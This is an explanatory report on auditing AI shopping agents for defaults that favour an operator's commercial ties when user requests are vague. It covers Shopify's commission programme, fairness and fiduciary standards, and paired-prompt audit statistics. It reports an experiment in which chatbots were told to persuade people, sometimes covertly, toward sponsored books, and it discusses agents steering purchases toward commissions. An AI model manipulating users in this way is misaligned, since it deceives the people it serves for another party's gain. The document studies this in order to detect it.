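# Auditing AI agents for commercially biased defaults under incomplete instructions

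## What an agent decides when a request leaves things out

An AI shopping agent is a program that searches for products, compares them and sometimes pays for them on a person's behalf. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and takes instructions in ordinary words. The request "buy AA batteries" doesn't specify the brand, pack size, seller or price, or whether the batteries should be rechargeable. The agent has to settle all of these points before it can place an order. An *underspecified instruction* is one like this, which leaves open at least one choice that the agent must make to carry it out. The agent's *default* is what it chooses when the instruction doesn't specify.

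Defaults matter commercially because the company behind an agent may earn more from one pack of batteries than from another. A *commercial tie* is any arrangement with that effect, whether through ownership, commission or advertising. A default is *commercially biased* when it depends on such a tie in a way that the option's value to the user does not explain. This definition takes some care to apply. Auditing an agent for this bias means testing whether its defaults serve the company at the user's expense.

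When a request leaves something out, the model may fill the gap based on tendencies it learned in training. It may instead follow the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user usually never sees. The *operator*, the company that deploys the model in a product, writes these instructions. The operator may have trained the model too, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, or it may use another company's. The *retrieval ranking* may also have narrowed the choice, since a search system selects and orders the products before the model sees any of them. Working out which part produced a given default is called *attribution*, and it requires separate experiments.

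### From the request to the order

The agent starts with the user's request and any other information it has stored. According to Search Engine Land's *How ChatGPT search ranks products and merchants*, a 2025 summary of OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may add details from the user's custom instructions and from its saved memory, such as a past dislike of clowns when the user wants a dog costume. So someone who once mentioned owning a battery charger may have unknowingly indicated that an order for batteries means rechargeable ones. For a new user, the model has to rely on what the words usually mean, presumably disposable alkaline batteries, unless the system prompt directs it otherwise.

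The agent could also ask the user, which hands the choice back. In *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas*, Soper and Day (2025) reported that when Bloomberg asked several shopping bots what to buy a mother for Christmas, only Amazon's Rufus first asked about her interests and the price range. This was a single question in November 2025, and that same week OpenAI released a shopping tool that asks users about things like budget, colour and size, so the result shouldn't be used to rank today's products. But whether an agent asks, and what it asks about, depends on its training and system prompt. An agent that asks about the budget but never about the seller still chooses the seller by default. Agents can also only ask so much, since few people would put up with five questions about batteries.

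Next the agent fetches products. Shopify, whose software runs online stores, offers agents a common catalogue for this. According to Shopify's *Global Catalog MCP*, the model writes a search phrase and can add filters, such as a price range, a minimum rating or a list of shops. The catalogue returns ten products by default and at most fifty at a time. It holds more than a billion listings, according to UA.News' *Shopify to open over 1 billion product listings to AI agents*, so this step excludes nearly all of them.

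Both the model and the company that builds the agent can narrow a search. The company can save a catalogue configuration with its own filters and a phrase that Shopify puts in front of every query. If the model requests something outside the saved filters, the filters "always take precedence", according to Shopify's *About Catalogs*. The company could therefore limit every search to shops it chooses, and the user would see no sign of it.

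Ranking also determines other details the user left out, especially the seller. When several merchants offer the same item in ChatGPT, OpenAI ranks them on factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. In 2025, Search Engine Land reported that the factors then also included whether a merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside the chat on which OpenAI charged merchants a fee. OpenAI said at the time that Instant Checkout items got no preferential ranking. These statements can both be true if OpenAI was referring to the ranking of products and the report to the ranking of sellers of the same product. But a person who asks for AA batteries has specified neither a product nor a seller.

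Once it has a list of products, the agent can inspect each one for sizes, prices and checkout links. The user has not said what counts as evidence of quality, so the agent relies on the catalogue's data. Shopify generates or enriches some of the text, including product descriptions and top features, and warns that these fields may vary in accuracy. Numbers can also mislead. In a test published in Search Engine Journal (2026), two Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, were given a choice of water bottles. They picked the same bottle 84 times out of 100. The catalogue listed it with 447,221 reviews, but the store's own page showed 6,537. The test was small and covered only one product, but the models favoured a bottle with a doubtful review count without any commercial instruction.

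The agent then has to choose without a rule from the user for trading price against quality, or a large pack against a small one. It might pick the pack that is cheapest per battery, the best rated, or the first on the list. The rule can also come from the system prompt, which is the easiest place for an operator to write in a preference.

Payment is the last step, and for now a person can usually approve or reject it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announced a way for the company's personal agents, called dots, to pay without access to the user's card details. The wallet requires a security check for every purchase and was first offered to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before approving. The user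 can therefore reject the batteries the agent chose, but the listed details don't include the batteries it passed over.

Users may also get fewer chances to reject a purchase before it goes through. OpenAI plans to let them delegate purchases within preset spending limits, product categories and time periods. In October 2026, Walmart announced that customers would approve each agent purchase by default but could let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to MediaNews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Under any of those limits, an agent could buy a pack of batteries without asking. People seem wary of this. MediaNews also cites a survey by the identity-software company Okta in which only 31% would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

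### How the company can earn from the choice

The most obvious commercial tie is ownership. If a retailer runs the agent and also sells batteries under its own label, then with every vague request for batteries the agent has to choose between an *owned seller*, which belongs to the company behind the agent, and *unaffiliated sellers*, which have no commercial tie to it. Concern about such favoritism predates agents. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* noted in 2025 that both Google and Amazon have been accused of putting their own products or preferred merchants first.

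Advertising can earn a company more than the sale itself. Soper and Day put Amazon's expected advertising income for 2025 at almost $70 billion, earned by persuading shoppers to click on ads while they search. Amazon now also sells "sponsored prompts" inside its assistant Alexa for Shopping. City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails* cites Amazon data showing that shoppers who click one buy 48% more often and spend 21% more than those who do not. People who click may have been readier to buy in the first place, so the prompts may not have caused all of the difference. BetaKit's *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* reported that OpenAI launched an app in September 2026 through which Shopify merchants can buy labeled ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* that product results are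 separate from these and are not ads.

Commissions on purchases made through AI agents can change, so an auditor has to establish which commercial ties exist on the day of the test. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, it charged merchants an undisclosed fee per completed purchase, and Fortune (2025) relayed its assurance that the fee did not affect the results. OpenAI later stepped back from the feature and let merchants use their own checkouts. By early October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel*, ChatGPT, Google, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta all charged Shopify stores nothing. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI also takes no cut of Wallet purchases initially.

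### Shopify's promoted placements

Shopify's programme is a good case to study in detail because Shopify publishes the terms on which it pays the companies behind agents. In the July 2026 version of Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*, the company that builds an agent (the "developer") earned 0.3% of the purchases it brought in. The rate was the same for every eligible product, so developers, as Shopify pointed out, didn't need to compare rates when deciding what to promote. Extra commission from stores was planned but not yet available.

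The plan took effect in October, when Shopify's developer changelog recorded that promoted placements now included Shop Campaigns, the programme through which stores pay for promotion. The November entries record no further change. Under the current terms in Shopify's *Earn with promoted placements*, a store with an active US campaign that covers outside platforms adds its own commission to the 0.3% base rate. Shopify's example is a trail-running shoe with a total rate of 1.5%, a figure that in July referred to an extra on top of the base. On a $60 pair, the developer would earn 18 cents at the base rate and 90 cents at the higher one. These sums are small, but the developer now earns five times as much on one shoe as on another at the same price, a difference that did not exist in July. The developer earns nothing on products from merchants outside Shopify.

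The commission rate appears in the search results, in the same record as the price and the rating, so it is available to the model when it chooses a product unless the operator removes it. Whether and how the rate affects that choice is an open question. The Search Engine Journal writer had not tested a commission figure, and any effect will depend on the model and the developer's instructions. Shopify mixes promoted products into the ranked results and does not state whether a higher commission also moves a product up.

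The developer earns the store's extra commission only if the buyer completes the order in Shop, Shopify's own app and website. Links for products that carry the extra commission lead there instead of to the store. If the agent fills the cart and starts the checkout through Shopify's programming interfaces, the developer earns only the base rate, even where the search result displays 1.5%. The developer therefore has a financial incentive to have the agent send users to Shop. Shopify also takes back the commission on returned goods, which gives the developer some reason to avoid choices that users will send back.

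Outsiders can read these terms but can hardly observe them in practice, because the programme is an invitation-only preview, developers who have not joined receive ordinary results, and Shopify's documentation names no participant. In July, a developer had to request promoted placements in each search. Now a setting on the saved catalogue turns them on, and for developers in the programme that setting is on by default in new catalogues. The case establishes an incentive, but nobody has shown that any agent acts on it.

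### Why users seldom notice

Shopify tells developers to label promoted products and to make clear, before the buyer acts, that the developer may earn a commission, but it lets them choose the wording. Such a label protects buyers only if they notice and understand it and choose differently because of it, and the best available experiment gives little reason to expect that.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers each pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest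 on average. People choosing without any influence would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
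| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The most important comparison is between the chatbot that described every book neutrally and the one instructed to persuade. Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself to how often participants chose a sponsored book, while an instruction to persuade more than doubled the rate. Labelling the sponsored books lowered it by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have a modest benefit, particularly as the labelled condition ran in a separate study about two weeks after the one with open persuasion and no labels, but more than half of the participants who saw the labels chose a sponsored book.

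Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. Most of the zeros come from people who suspected nothing. Under open persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, and those who did were right about which books were promoted 80.1% of the time. Adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly were more strongly associated with a sponsored choice than praising the sponsored book was. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. These tactics may partly explain why so few people reported bias, since readers on guard against a sales pitch are not looking for dull descriptions of other books.

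Salvi and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of cheap product in a single session, in a simplified shop where buyers did not have to weigh the cost as they would with their own money. They also note that they assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real advertiser could match products to people and might do better.

The experiment's larger limitation for agents that buy is that it measured how well a chatbot persuades a person. The participants saw several books, read about them and made the choice themselves. Someone who tells an agent to buy AA batteries may see one pack, or none until the parcel comes, so the 61.2% does not estimate how often an agent would pick a sponsored product. The detection figures do not apply directly either, though people seem unlikely to be better at detection when they see fewer options.

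## When a default counts as commercially biased

Suppose an auditor finds that a retailer's agent nearly always chooses the retailer's own brand when told to "buy AA batteries". The agent may be favouring the company, or those batteries may be the best on offer. Before calling the default biased, the auditor needs a standard for how much influence a commercial tie is allowed to have. Three competing standards lead to different verdicts in cases that auditors are likely to meet.

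Under *unawareness*, the tie must not affect the choice. If two packs have the same price, reviews and delivery time, the agent should treat them alike, whoever owns them. In *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, the Stanford researcher Haupt takes the name from work on algorithmic fairness and argues for a looser standard, under which the tie may influence the choice, but only through the option's value to the user. The *fiduciary* standard concerns the company's position rather than the agent's choices. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interest. On this view, a company with such a duty does wrong if it decides for users while it has a conflict of interest, even if no user ends up worse off.

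### The case against unawareness

Unawareness, which requires an agent to ignore who owns a product, is the easiest standard to test. An auditor can change only the owner's name in a listing and see whether the agent changes its choice. But products with otherwise identical listings can differ in ways that buyers care about, as economists who study platforms also argue. Packs from the company's own warehouse may arrive on time more often, even if the listing doesn't record this. An agent that has to ignore ownership then can't take that difference into account, though its user would want it to.

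An operator can formally satisfy unawareness and still favour its own products, because delivery method, return policy and seller ratings often reveal who owns an offer. Haupt calls such features *proxies*. If an operator hides the owner's name from the agent but tells it to prefer packs from the company's warehouse, the result may be much the same as if the agent could see the name.

Even ranking by price can be a proxy for favoring a company's own products. *How to implement the self-preferencing ban*, a policy paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives the example of Amazon ranking products by price because it knows its size makes its own products cheaper. Amazon could truthfully reply that shoppers want low prices. An outsider who sees only the ranking rule can't tell which reason led Amazon to choose it.

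### Haupt's definition

Haupt aims to express Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) mathematically. The article applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. When a gatekeeper ranks products and services, or indexes and crawls them for that purpose, it may not treat its own "more favourably" than "similar" ones from other companies. It must also apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to such ranking".

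The Act's definition of ranking includes the prominence that virtual assistants give to products, even if they present only one result. An assistant that proposes a single pack of batteries could therefore fall under the rule if the Commission has designated it. But the rule covers only the gatekeeper's own products and services, so favoring an independent shop's products in return for a commission seems to fall outside it.

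As Bruegel points out, the Act doesn't define "more favourably". It doesn't settle what makes two products "similar" either. Haupt's answer is that offers are similar if users would respond to them in the same way in the same position. He uses these symbols for each offer:

- **A** is affiliation: 1 if the offer belongs to the company or has another tie to it, 0 if not.
- **X** is the offer's features, such as price, delivery and reviews.
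- **R** is the company's action, such as the position it gives the offer.
- **Y** is the outcome: 1 if the user clicks or buys, 0 if not.
- **Y′** is the company's estimate of Y for each action it could take.
- **C** is the competition: the features and affiliations of all the other offers.

The estimate has to be *calibrated*, which means correct on average for every possible action r:

E[Y′(r) | X, A, C] = E[Y | X, A, C, do(R = r)]

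The term do(R = r) means setting the action to r, rather than observing offers that happened to receive it. Platforms put products at the top partly because they expect them to sell, so comparing top and bottom products mixes the effect of position with the product's appeal. If the company estimates that 10% of users would click on a pack in the top position, then on average 10% must click when the company puts such a pack there.

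The central condition is then:

A ⊥ R | Y′, C

The central condition is that R is independent of A given Y′ and C. Once an auditor knows the estimate (Y′) and the competing offers (C), learning who owns an offer (A) should add no information about how the company treated it (R). A further condition, Y ⊥ Y′ | A, R, C, requires that the estimate add no information about what users went on to do (Y) once the other three variables are known. The central condition works in both directions, so a company that disadvantages its own products also fails it. Haupt allows a one-sided version for a ban on self-preferencing alone.

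One of Haupt's examples shows where affiliation may enter. He models how much a user likes an offer as U = βX + αA + ρ(R) + ε, where β weighs the listed features, ρ is the lift from the offer's position and ε is random taste. The term α is the extra appeal that affiliation gives an offer with the same listed features. Under unawareness, the company must act as if α were zero, but Haupt lets α count because it changes how likely people are to buy. Strong proxies may also count only through the estimate of how likely people are to buy, so Amazon could consider price only to the extent that a lower price raises that likelihood.

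### The buy-box example

Haupt illustrates the reasoning with a *buy box*, a prominent slot that holds a single offer. When offers with comparable features occupy the box, 12% of viewers click the platform's own offers and 10% click other sellers' offers. The gap doesn't establish favouritism, since the platform's offers may be better in ways the listed features don't cover.

Haupt proposes assigning the box at random among offers with identical Y′. If owned and third-party offers then get equally many clicks, and both do better in the box than out of it, he concludes that merit explained the original gap. If the owned offers still get more clicks, he takes this as a sign of self-preferencing.

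The example doesn't quite test the definition, because it compares clicks and the definition concerns which offers get the box. Suppose 10% of viewers would click on either of two battery packs if it were in the box. The packs pass the click comparison. But if the platform gives the box to its own pack nine times in ten, placement depends on ownership and the platform fails the central condition. A gap in clicks that remains under random assignment, meanwhile, may only mean that the estimate was too low for owned offers. An auditor would also have to count how often owned and third-party offers with the same estimate get the box.

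### From rankings to agents

Haupt writes that the framework applies "verbatim" to consumer AI agents. For these agents, A records whether a merchant, an offer or a step in the agent's plan is tied to the agent's provider, R is the solution the agent proposes, and Y′ is the agent's prediction of the user's "utility or success". Favouritism can enter when the agent decides which merchants to consider, which pages to open, what to summarise or what to put in the cart. Haupt also shows that a platform fails the definition if there is favouritism at any one point where it steers users. An agent would therefore still be biased if it made a neutral final choice from a list that the operator had already filtered in the operator's favour.

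Regulators have not adopted this reading of the law. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) found that Google Search ranked Alphabet's own services, including comparison shopping and flights, more favourably than similar services from other companies. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission judged similarity by what the services do and rejected Alphabet's argument that services are similar only if users see them as alternatives. Haupt instead defines similarity by how users respond. The two tests differ partly because the Commission compared whole services and Haupt compares individual offers, but a company could plausibly satisfy his definition and still break the law. The decision doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews or AI Mode, so it leaves open how the article applies when an AI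 system writes the answer.

### The fiduciary standard

Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that companies behind AI assistants can owe their users a duty of loyalty. His model case is a trustee who invests a fund's money in a business from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because nobody can rely on judgement she exercised under that conflict of interest.

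The duty arises only when a company has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for the user, and the user reasonably relies on this. Lange argues that an assistant's design can amount to such an undertaking even if the company denies it in the contract. A shopping bot that someone uses once would probably not qualify, but a general assistant that has learned a user's preferences over months would.

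A company under this duty must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must *neutralise* the conflict, so that the interest doesn't shape its decisions, and if that fails, it must stop the activity. Having a financial interest is therefore not always a breach. Lange writes mainly about companies that profit from keeping users engaged, and he thinks neutralisation is hard there because engagement is closely tied to what the company trains the system to do. Sales commissions may be easier to neutralise. For instance, an operator in Shopify's programme could remove the commission rate from the search results before they reach the model, and keep it from the staff who write the system prompt.

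*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) would also accept disclosing a conflict of interest as one way to deal with it. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels made little difference to what people chose, so disclosure alone looks like weak protection.

Erickson acknowledges that conversational agents have no such legal duty today, and courts may be slow to create one. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled on the cases of three people who had bought used cars on credit. The lenders had paid the dealers commissions, which the dealers disclosed only partly or not at all, according to the law firm Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*. The court held that such payments are not bribes unless the dealer owes the customer a fiduciary duty of loyalty, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*. An agent's operator could argue that it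 is in the same position as the dealer.

Lange's duty governs how the company makes decisions, not what the agent does, so an auditor can't prove or rule out a breach from test purchases alone, however many they make. The evidence would have to come from contracts, staff incentives and records of how the company trained and instructed the agent.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each standard to cases where the answer isn't obvious. The last column assumes that the company owes its users a fiduciary duty, except in the shop case.

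| Case | Unawareness | Haupt | Fiduciary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owned product is also the best buy | Unbiased if the agent would choose it under any owner | Unbiased if its value explains the choice | Breach, unless the company has neutralised the conflict |
| Every seller pays the same commission | Unbiased between sellers | Unbiased between sellers | A conflict remains |
| The famous brand also advertises | Unbiased if the advertising deal has no effect | Unbiased if users value the brand enough to explain the choice | A conflict remains |
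| A shop openly sells only its own range | No outside seller to compare | No outside seller to compare | Probably no duty |
| The tie decides between equally good products | Biased | Biased | Breach |

When the European Commission fined Google, Commission executive vice-president Teresa Ribera said that products should succeed because they are better, not because of who owns them (Taştan Sevinç, 2026, *EU Commission fines Google $1.02B over Digital Markets Act breaches*). Both unawareness and Haupt's definition fit that remark. They differ if the owned batteries are better only in some respect that the listing omits, such as reliable delivery. Haupt's definition lets the agent treat ownership as evidence of that advantage, while unawareness does not.

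If every seller pays the same commission rate, the company has no financial reason to prefer one seller, but it still earns more when the user buys a more expensive pack of batteries. At Shopify's base rate of 0.3%, a developer earns 3 cents on a $10 pack and 6 cents on a $20 pack. Haupt's A is either 0 or 1, so it would not capture this difference, and an auditor should record the amount the company earns instead. The company also earns nothing if the agent advises the user to recharge the batteries they already have.

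An agent that often picks a leading battery brand will often pick an advertiser, because large brands advertise, so that pattern is not evidence of bias. The auditor needs to know whether the agent would choose differently if the brand stopped paying or a less familiar brand started paying. The brand name can also be a proxy for advertising. Under Haupt's definition, fame can justify a choice only to the extent that it makes users want the product.

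When a shop's agent chooses only among the shop's own products, ownership can't explain why it picked one over another, although the shop may still steer users towards products with higher margins. Leaving out other sellers doesn't seem biased in itself, since the shop has presumably not promised to search the whole market. British law similarly distinguishes ordinary arm's-length deals from the rare relationships that require "single-minded loyalty" (Stephenson Harwood, *Fiduciary focus*, 2025). Leaving out other sellers does count as bias if the shop presents its agent as an independent adviser, or if a general-purpose agent limits its search to the operator's own shops without telling users. In Haupt's terms, the choice of which merchants to consider is then part of R.

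If two packs are equally good and the agent always buys the one that pays a commission, the user loses nothing, but the unaffiliated seller loses every sale. The default still meets the definition of commercial bias, because the option's value can't explain it. The Commission also doesn't require proof of harm before it finds a breach of Article 6(5). An auditor should report the default as biased and state separately that the user lost nothing.

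### Mistakes, popular brands and reasonable guesses

An agent can choose badly without favouring anyone, as when the models in Search Engine Journal's test picked the water bottle with the doubtful review count. Erickson accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. Errors become a sign of commercial bias when they correlate with the commercial tie. If a catalogue inflated review counts only for owned products, the agent would overestimate those products and fail Haupt's calibration requirement, even if nobody had intended it.

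An agent's preference for popular brands may come from training and have nothing to do with who pays the operator. It can still cost users money, but it is commercially biased only if the choice depends on the brand's commercial tie to the operator.

An agent can make a reasonable guess and still disappoint the user, for example by buying disposable batteries for a new user who wanted rechargeable ones. Calibration concerns averages over many requests, so a default can be wrong for one user and still be unbiased. For the same reason, a single purchase of the company's own brand is weak evidence of bias.

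### Whether clicks and purchases measure value

The most serious objection to Haupt's definition is that it measures value by clicks or purchases, and steering changes both. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was told to persuade them. A company that used those choices to estimate demand would find high demand for sponsored books, so recommending them would seem justified.

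Part of the reply is to define R broadly enough to include what the agent says about a product. The company has to estimate how each book would sell with and without the sales pitch. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, other books should on average have sold just as well with the same pitch. Sponsorship alone determined which books got the pitch, so the chatbot fails Haupt's condition. This reply doesn't work if years of earlier steering have made people prefer the company's brand, because that preference is now part of α.

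Agents that buy for users raise a further problem, because the agent makes the purchase, so it reveals little about what the user wanted. Haupt writes that his Y measures only similarity, not merit. That may be enough for a law that protects competing sellers, but an audit on behalf of users needs to measure what is good for them. The best solution is to keep the structure of his definition and replace Y with such a measure. He already allows for richer outcomes than clicks, and for agents he refers to the user's utility.

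An auditor could check whether users keep the product, buy it again, or would have chosen it themselves from the full list. But Lange calls satisfaction an imperfect proxy for users' interests, and these measures can miss the small losses that a biased default is likely to cause. Few people return a pack of batteries because it cost fifty cents too much. To detect such losses, the auditor has to compare price and quality directly and justify how much weight to give each.

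## Comparing vague and detailed versions of the same request

An auditor can test how an agent handles a choice the user left open by sending a second request that specifies the choice and checking whether the agent buys something else. The two requests are *paired prompts*, meaning they are identical except for one feature, so the auditor can attribute a difference in the agent's choices to that feature. Here the feature is how much the user specifies. The vague request might be "buy AA batteries", and the detailed one "buy 20 disposable alkaline AA batteries at the lowest price per battery, from any seller".

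Suppose the agent buys the operator's own brand after the vague request and a cheaper brand after the detailed one. Vague requests can lead to worse purchases even when nobody has a commercial interest in the outcome, so this difference suggests but doesn't establish that the agent took advantage of the details the user left out.

### Writing the two versions

The easiest way to write a pair is to start with the detailed request and delete details from it, so the remaining words stay the same. *ChatShop* (2024) did this with 1,500 shopping instructions from WebShop, a simulated online store for testing agents, reducing each to a basic description of the type of item.

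*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a shopping agent rate how much a request leaves open on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that exactly one solution is correct, and 0.5 means that the request leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. The agent has to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option. This question is useful for auditors too, because many people care whether their batteries are rechargeable but few care which warehouse they come from. The score is a model's judgement, so an auditor who uses it should have people check a sample.

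A detailed version that adds several details at once can show whether detail matters, but not which detail. For example, the Shopify catalogue test in Search Engine Journal compared "mineral sunscreen SPF 50" with "mineral sunscreen SPF 50, under $25, for oily skin", which adds both a budget and a skin type. To separate their effects, an auditor would need one version with only the budget and another with only the skin type.

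The added details must also leave the agent a choice of seller, so at least one of the operator's own offers and one unaffiliated offer should satisfy every detail in the request. If the operator's own sunscreen costs $30, a $25 limit rules it out, and the agent will appear unbiased whatever its tendencies.

Some agents will respond to the vague version with a question. Any informative answer would make the request more detailed, so the auditor needs a fixed reply, such as "you choose". The auditor should also record how often the agent asks.

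Existing benchmarks don't necessarily include vague and detailed versions of the same request. WebMall, which *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) uses to compare ways of connecting agents to shops, has 91 tasks, including specific searches, vague searches and searches for the cheapest offer. But the cheapest-offer tasks aren't the other searches with a price condition added, so comparing results between those categories would mix the effect of the wording with the effect of the product.

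### What vagueness does without a commercial interest

City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* advises shoppers to rephrase a request and compare the answers. It adds that commercial incentives are influencing the results if they change markedly when the assistant leaves out sponsored items. Neither comparison is enough by itself to show commercial influence. If the best product is sponsored, even an unbiased agent must choose another when sponsored items are excluded. Rephrasing can also change what an agent buys for non-commercial reasons.

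Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University found that wording can have a large effect. According to Market Business News, they tested eight language models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model sees a piece of product information only after requesting it. In one experiment, the models chose between coffee products, and the researchers varied whether the goal clearly asked for the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and whether each inspection was free or carried a simulated cost of $10.

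When inspection was free, the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price in 94% of sessions on average with the specific goal and 89% with the vague one. With the $10 inspection cost, the figures were 83% and 29%. Vague wording therefore lowered the rate by 5 percentage points when inspection was free and by 54 points with the $10 cost.

The design also let the researchers see which information the models had requested. Given the vague goal and the $10 cost, the models often skipped the package weight and the cents part of the price. A model that doesn't know how much coffee is in the bag can't work out the price per gram, even if it is good at arithmetic. Because real shops don't list dollars and cents separately, the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, though models could still skip the weight.

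The $10 charge is artificial, and a model might sensibly refuse to pay it to learn the weight of a bag of coffee. Real lookups cost less, though they still take time and computing power. An operator that limits them to save money could still cause poor purchases, especially after vague requests, even if it earns no more from one seller than another. An auditor who compared only the two wordings could easily mistake this for commercial bias.

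The sizes of these effects are less certain than the general pattern. The working paper, revised in October 2026, has not been peer reviewed, and results differed by model. Market Business News reports averages without giving the number of sessions, so their margins of error are unclear.

An auditor may learn as much from the record of an agent's lookups as from its final choices. An agent that never checks pack sizes has a general problem with comparing value, but it would be much more suspicious if the agent skipped this check only for unaffiliated sellers.

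### A stable default with no known tie

An agent can choose consistently even when a request is vague. In the Search Engine Journal test, Claude Opus 5 chose the same medium-roast coffee 48 times out of 50 when the request was only "coffee beans".

The writer searched Shopify's catalogue once for each of six products and saved the top 20 results. The writer then gave the same lists to three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and told them to choose the one result from each list that they would buy for the person. Each model chose 50 times per product, in a fresh session each time, for a total of 900 choices. The models saw each result's title, store, price, rating, review count, summary and first three features. They had no shopping history, operator's system prompt or commission figures.

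Each model was fairly consistent. Averaged over the six products, Sonnet 5 chose its favourite 94% of the time, Opus 5 89% and Haiku 4.5 67%. But the three models did not all share a favourite for any product, and for three of the six, their favourites also came from different stores. For coffee, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 preferred a dark roast that had the most reviews. Opus 5 said that, without stated preferences, a medium roast was "the safest crowd-pleaser". It described its choice as "safe" or "safest" in 222 of its 300 answers.

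Opus 5 also chose an Owala water bottle all 50 times. An auditor might suspect a deal with Owala, but there was no known deal, so consistency by itself is weak evidence of commercial bias.

The test doesn't explain where these preferences came from, and it covers models from only one developer.

### The four-cell design

The auditor can run the vague and detailed versions of the request with and without the commercial tie to find out what the agent would choose without it. This produces four groups of runs, or *cells*. The auditor might create or remove the tie by planting a sponsorship in a system prompt or relabeling a product's owner. Everything else, including the model and the products, should stay the same.

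For each cell, the auditor calculates how often the agent chooses the affiliated seller, meaning the seller that has the tie in half of the cells. The same seller is in the other cells too, but without the tie. The figures in this table are invented, with 200 runs in each cell:

| Request | Tie present | Tie absent | Effect of the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| Detailed | 33% | 30% | 3 points |

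The measure is the tie's effect under the vague request minus its effect under the detailed request:

D = (0.62 − 0.40) − (0.33 − 0.30) = 0.19

The tie therefore raises the affiliated seller's share by 19 percentage points more when the request is vague, a comparison statisticians call a *difference in differences*. For the Tool-Lab figures, the same calculation uses inspection cost instead of a commercial tie. Inspection cost lowered the share of best-value choices by 60 points under the vague goal and 11 under the specific goal, a difference of 49 points.

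In the invented example, relying on a single pair would overstate the tie's effect. An auditor who could test only with the tie present would see 62% for the vague request and 33% for the detailed one, a gap of 29 points. But the gap is 10 points even without the tie, perhaps because the seller has a well-known name and the agent chooses that seller more often when it knows little about what the user wants. Subtracting those 10 points from 29 also gives 19.

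Chance affects all four percentages, so the result needs a margin of error. If the runs are independent, the standard error of D comes from adding p(1 − p)/n over the four cells and taking the square root, where p is the share in a cell and n is the number of runs:

SE = √[(0.2356 + 0.2400 + 0.2211 + 0.2100) / 200] ≈ 0.067

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 32 points. The interval excludes zero but is wide. With only 50 runs per cell, the same percentages would give an interval from about −7 to 45, which is compatible with no difference. Halving the original margin would take 800 runs per cell, or 3,200 in total.

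An auditor has to test the difference between the two effects directly, because the tie can have a statistically significant effect under the vague request and an insignificant one under the detailed request even when the data don't show that the effects differ. Suppose the shares were 52% and 40% for the vague request and 37% and 30% for the detailed one, again with 200 runs per cell. The 12-point effect would be significant and the 7-point effect would not, but the difference between them is only 5 points, with an interval from about −8 to 18.

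### Reading the result

An agent can be biased even when the difference is zero. If the detailed request in the first example had produced 52% with the tie and 30% without it, the tie would add 22 points under both requests and D would be zero, but the agent would still favour the affiliated seller however much the user specified. The auditor should report the tie's effect under each request as well as the difference. The 22 points under the vague request are the direct evidence that the tie influences the default, and D indicates how much of that influence the user could avoid by being specific.

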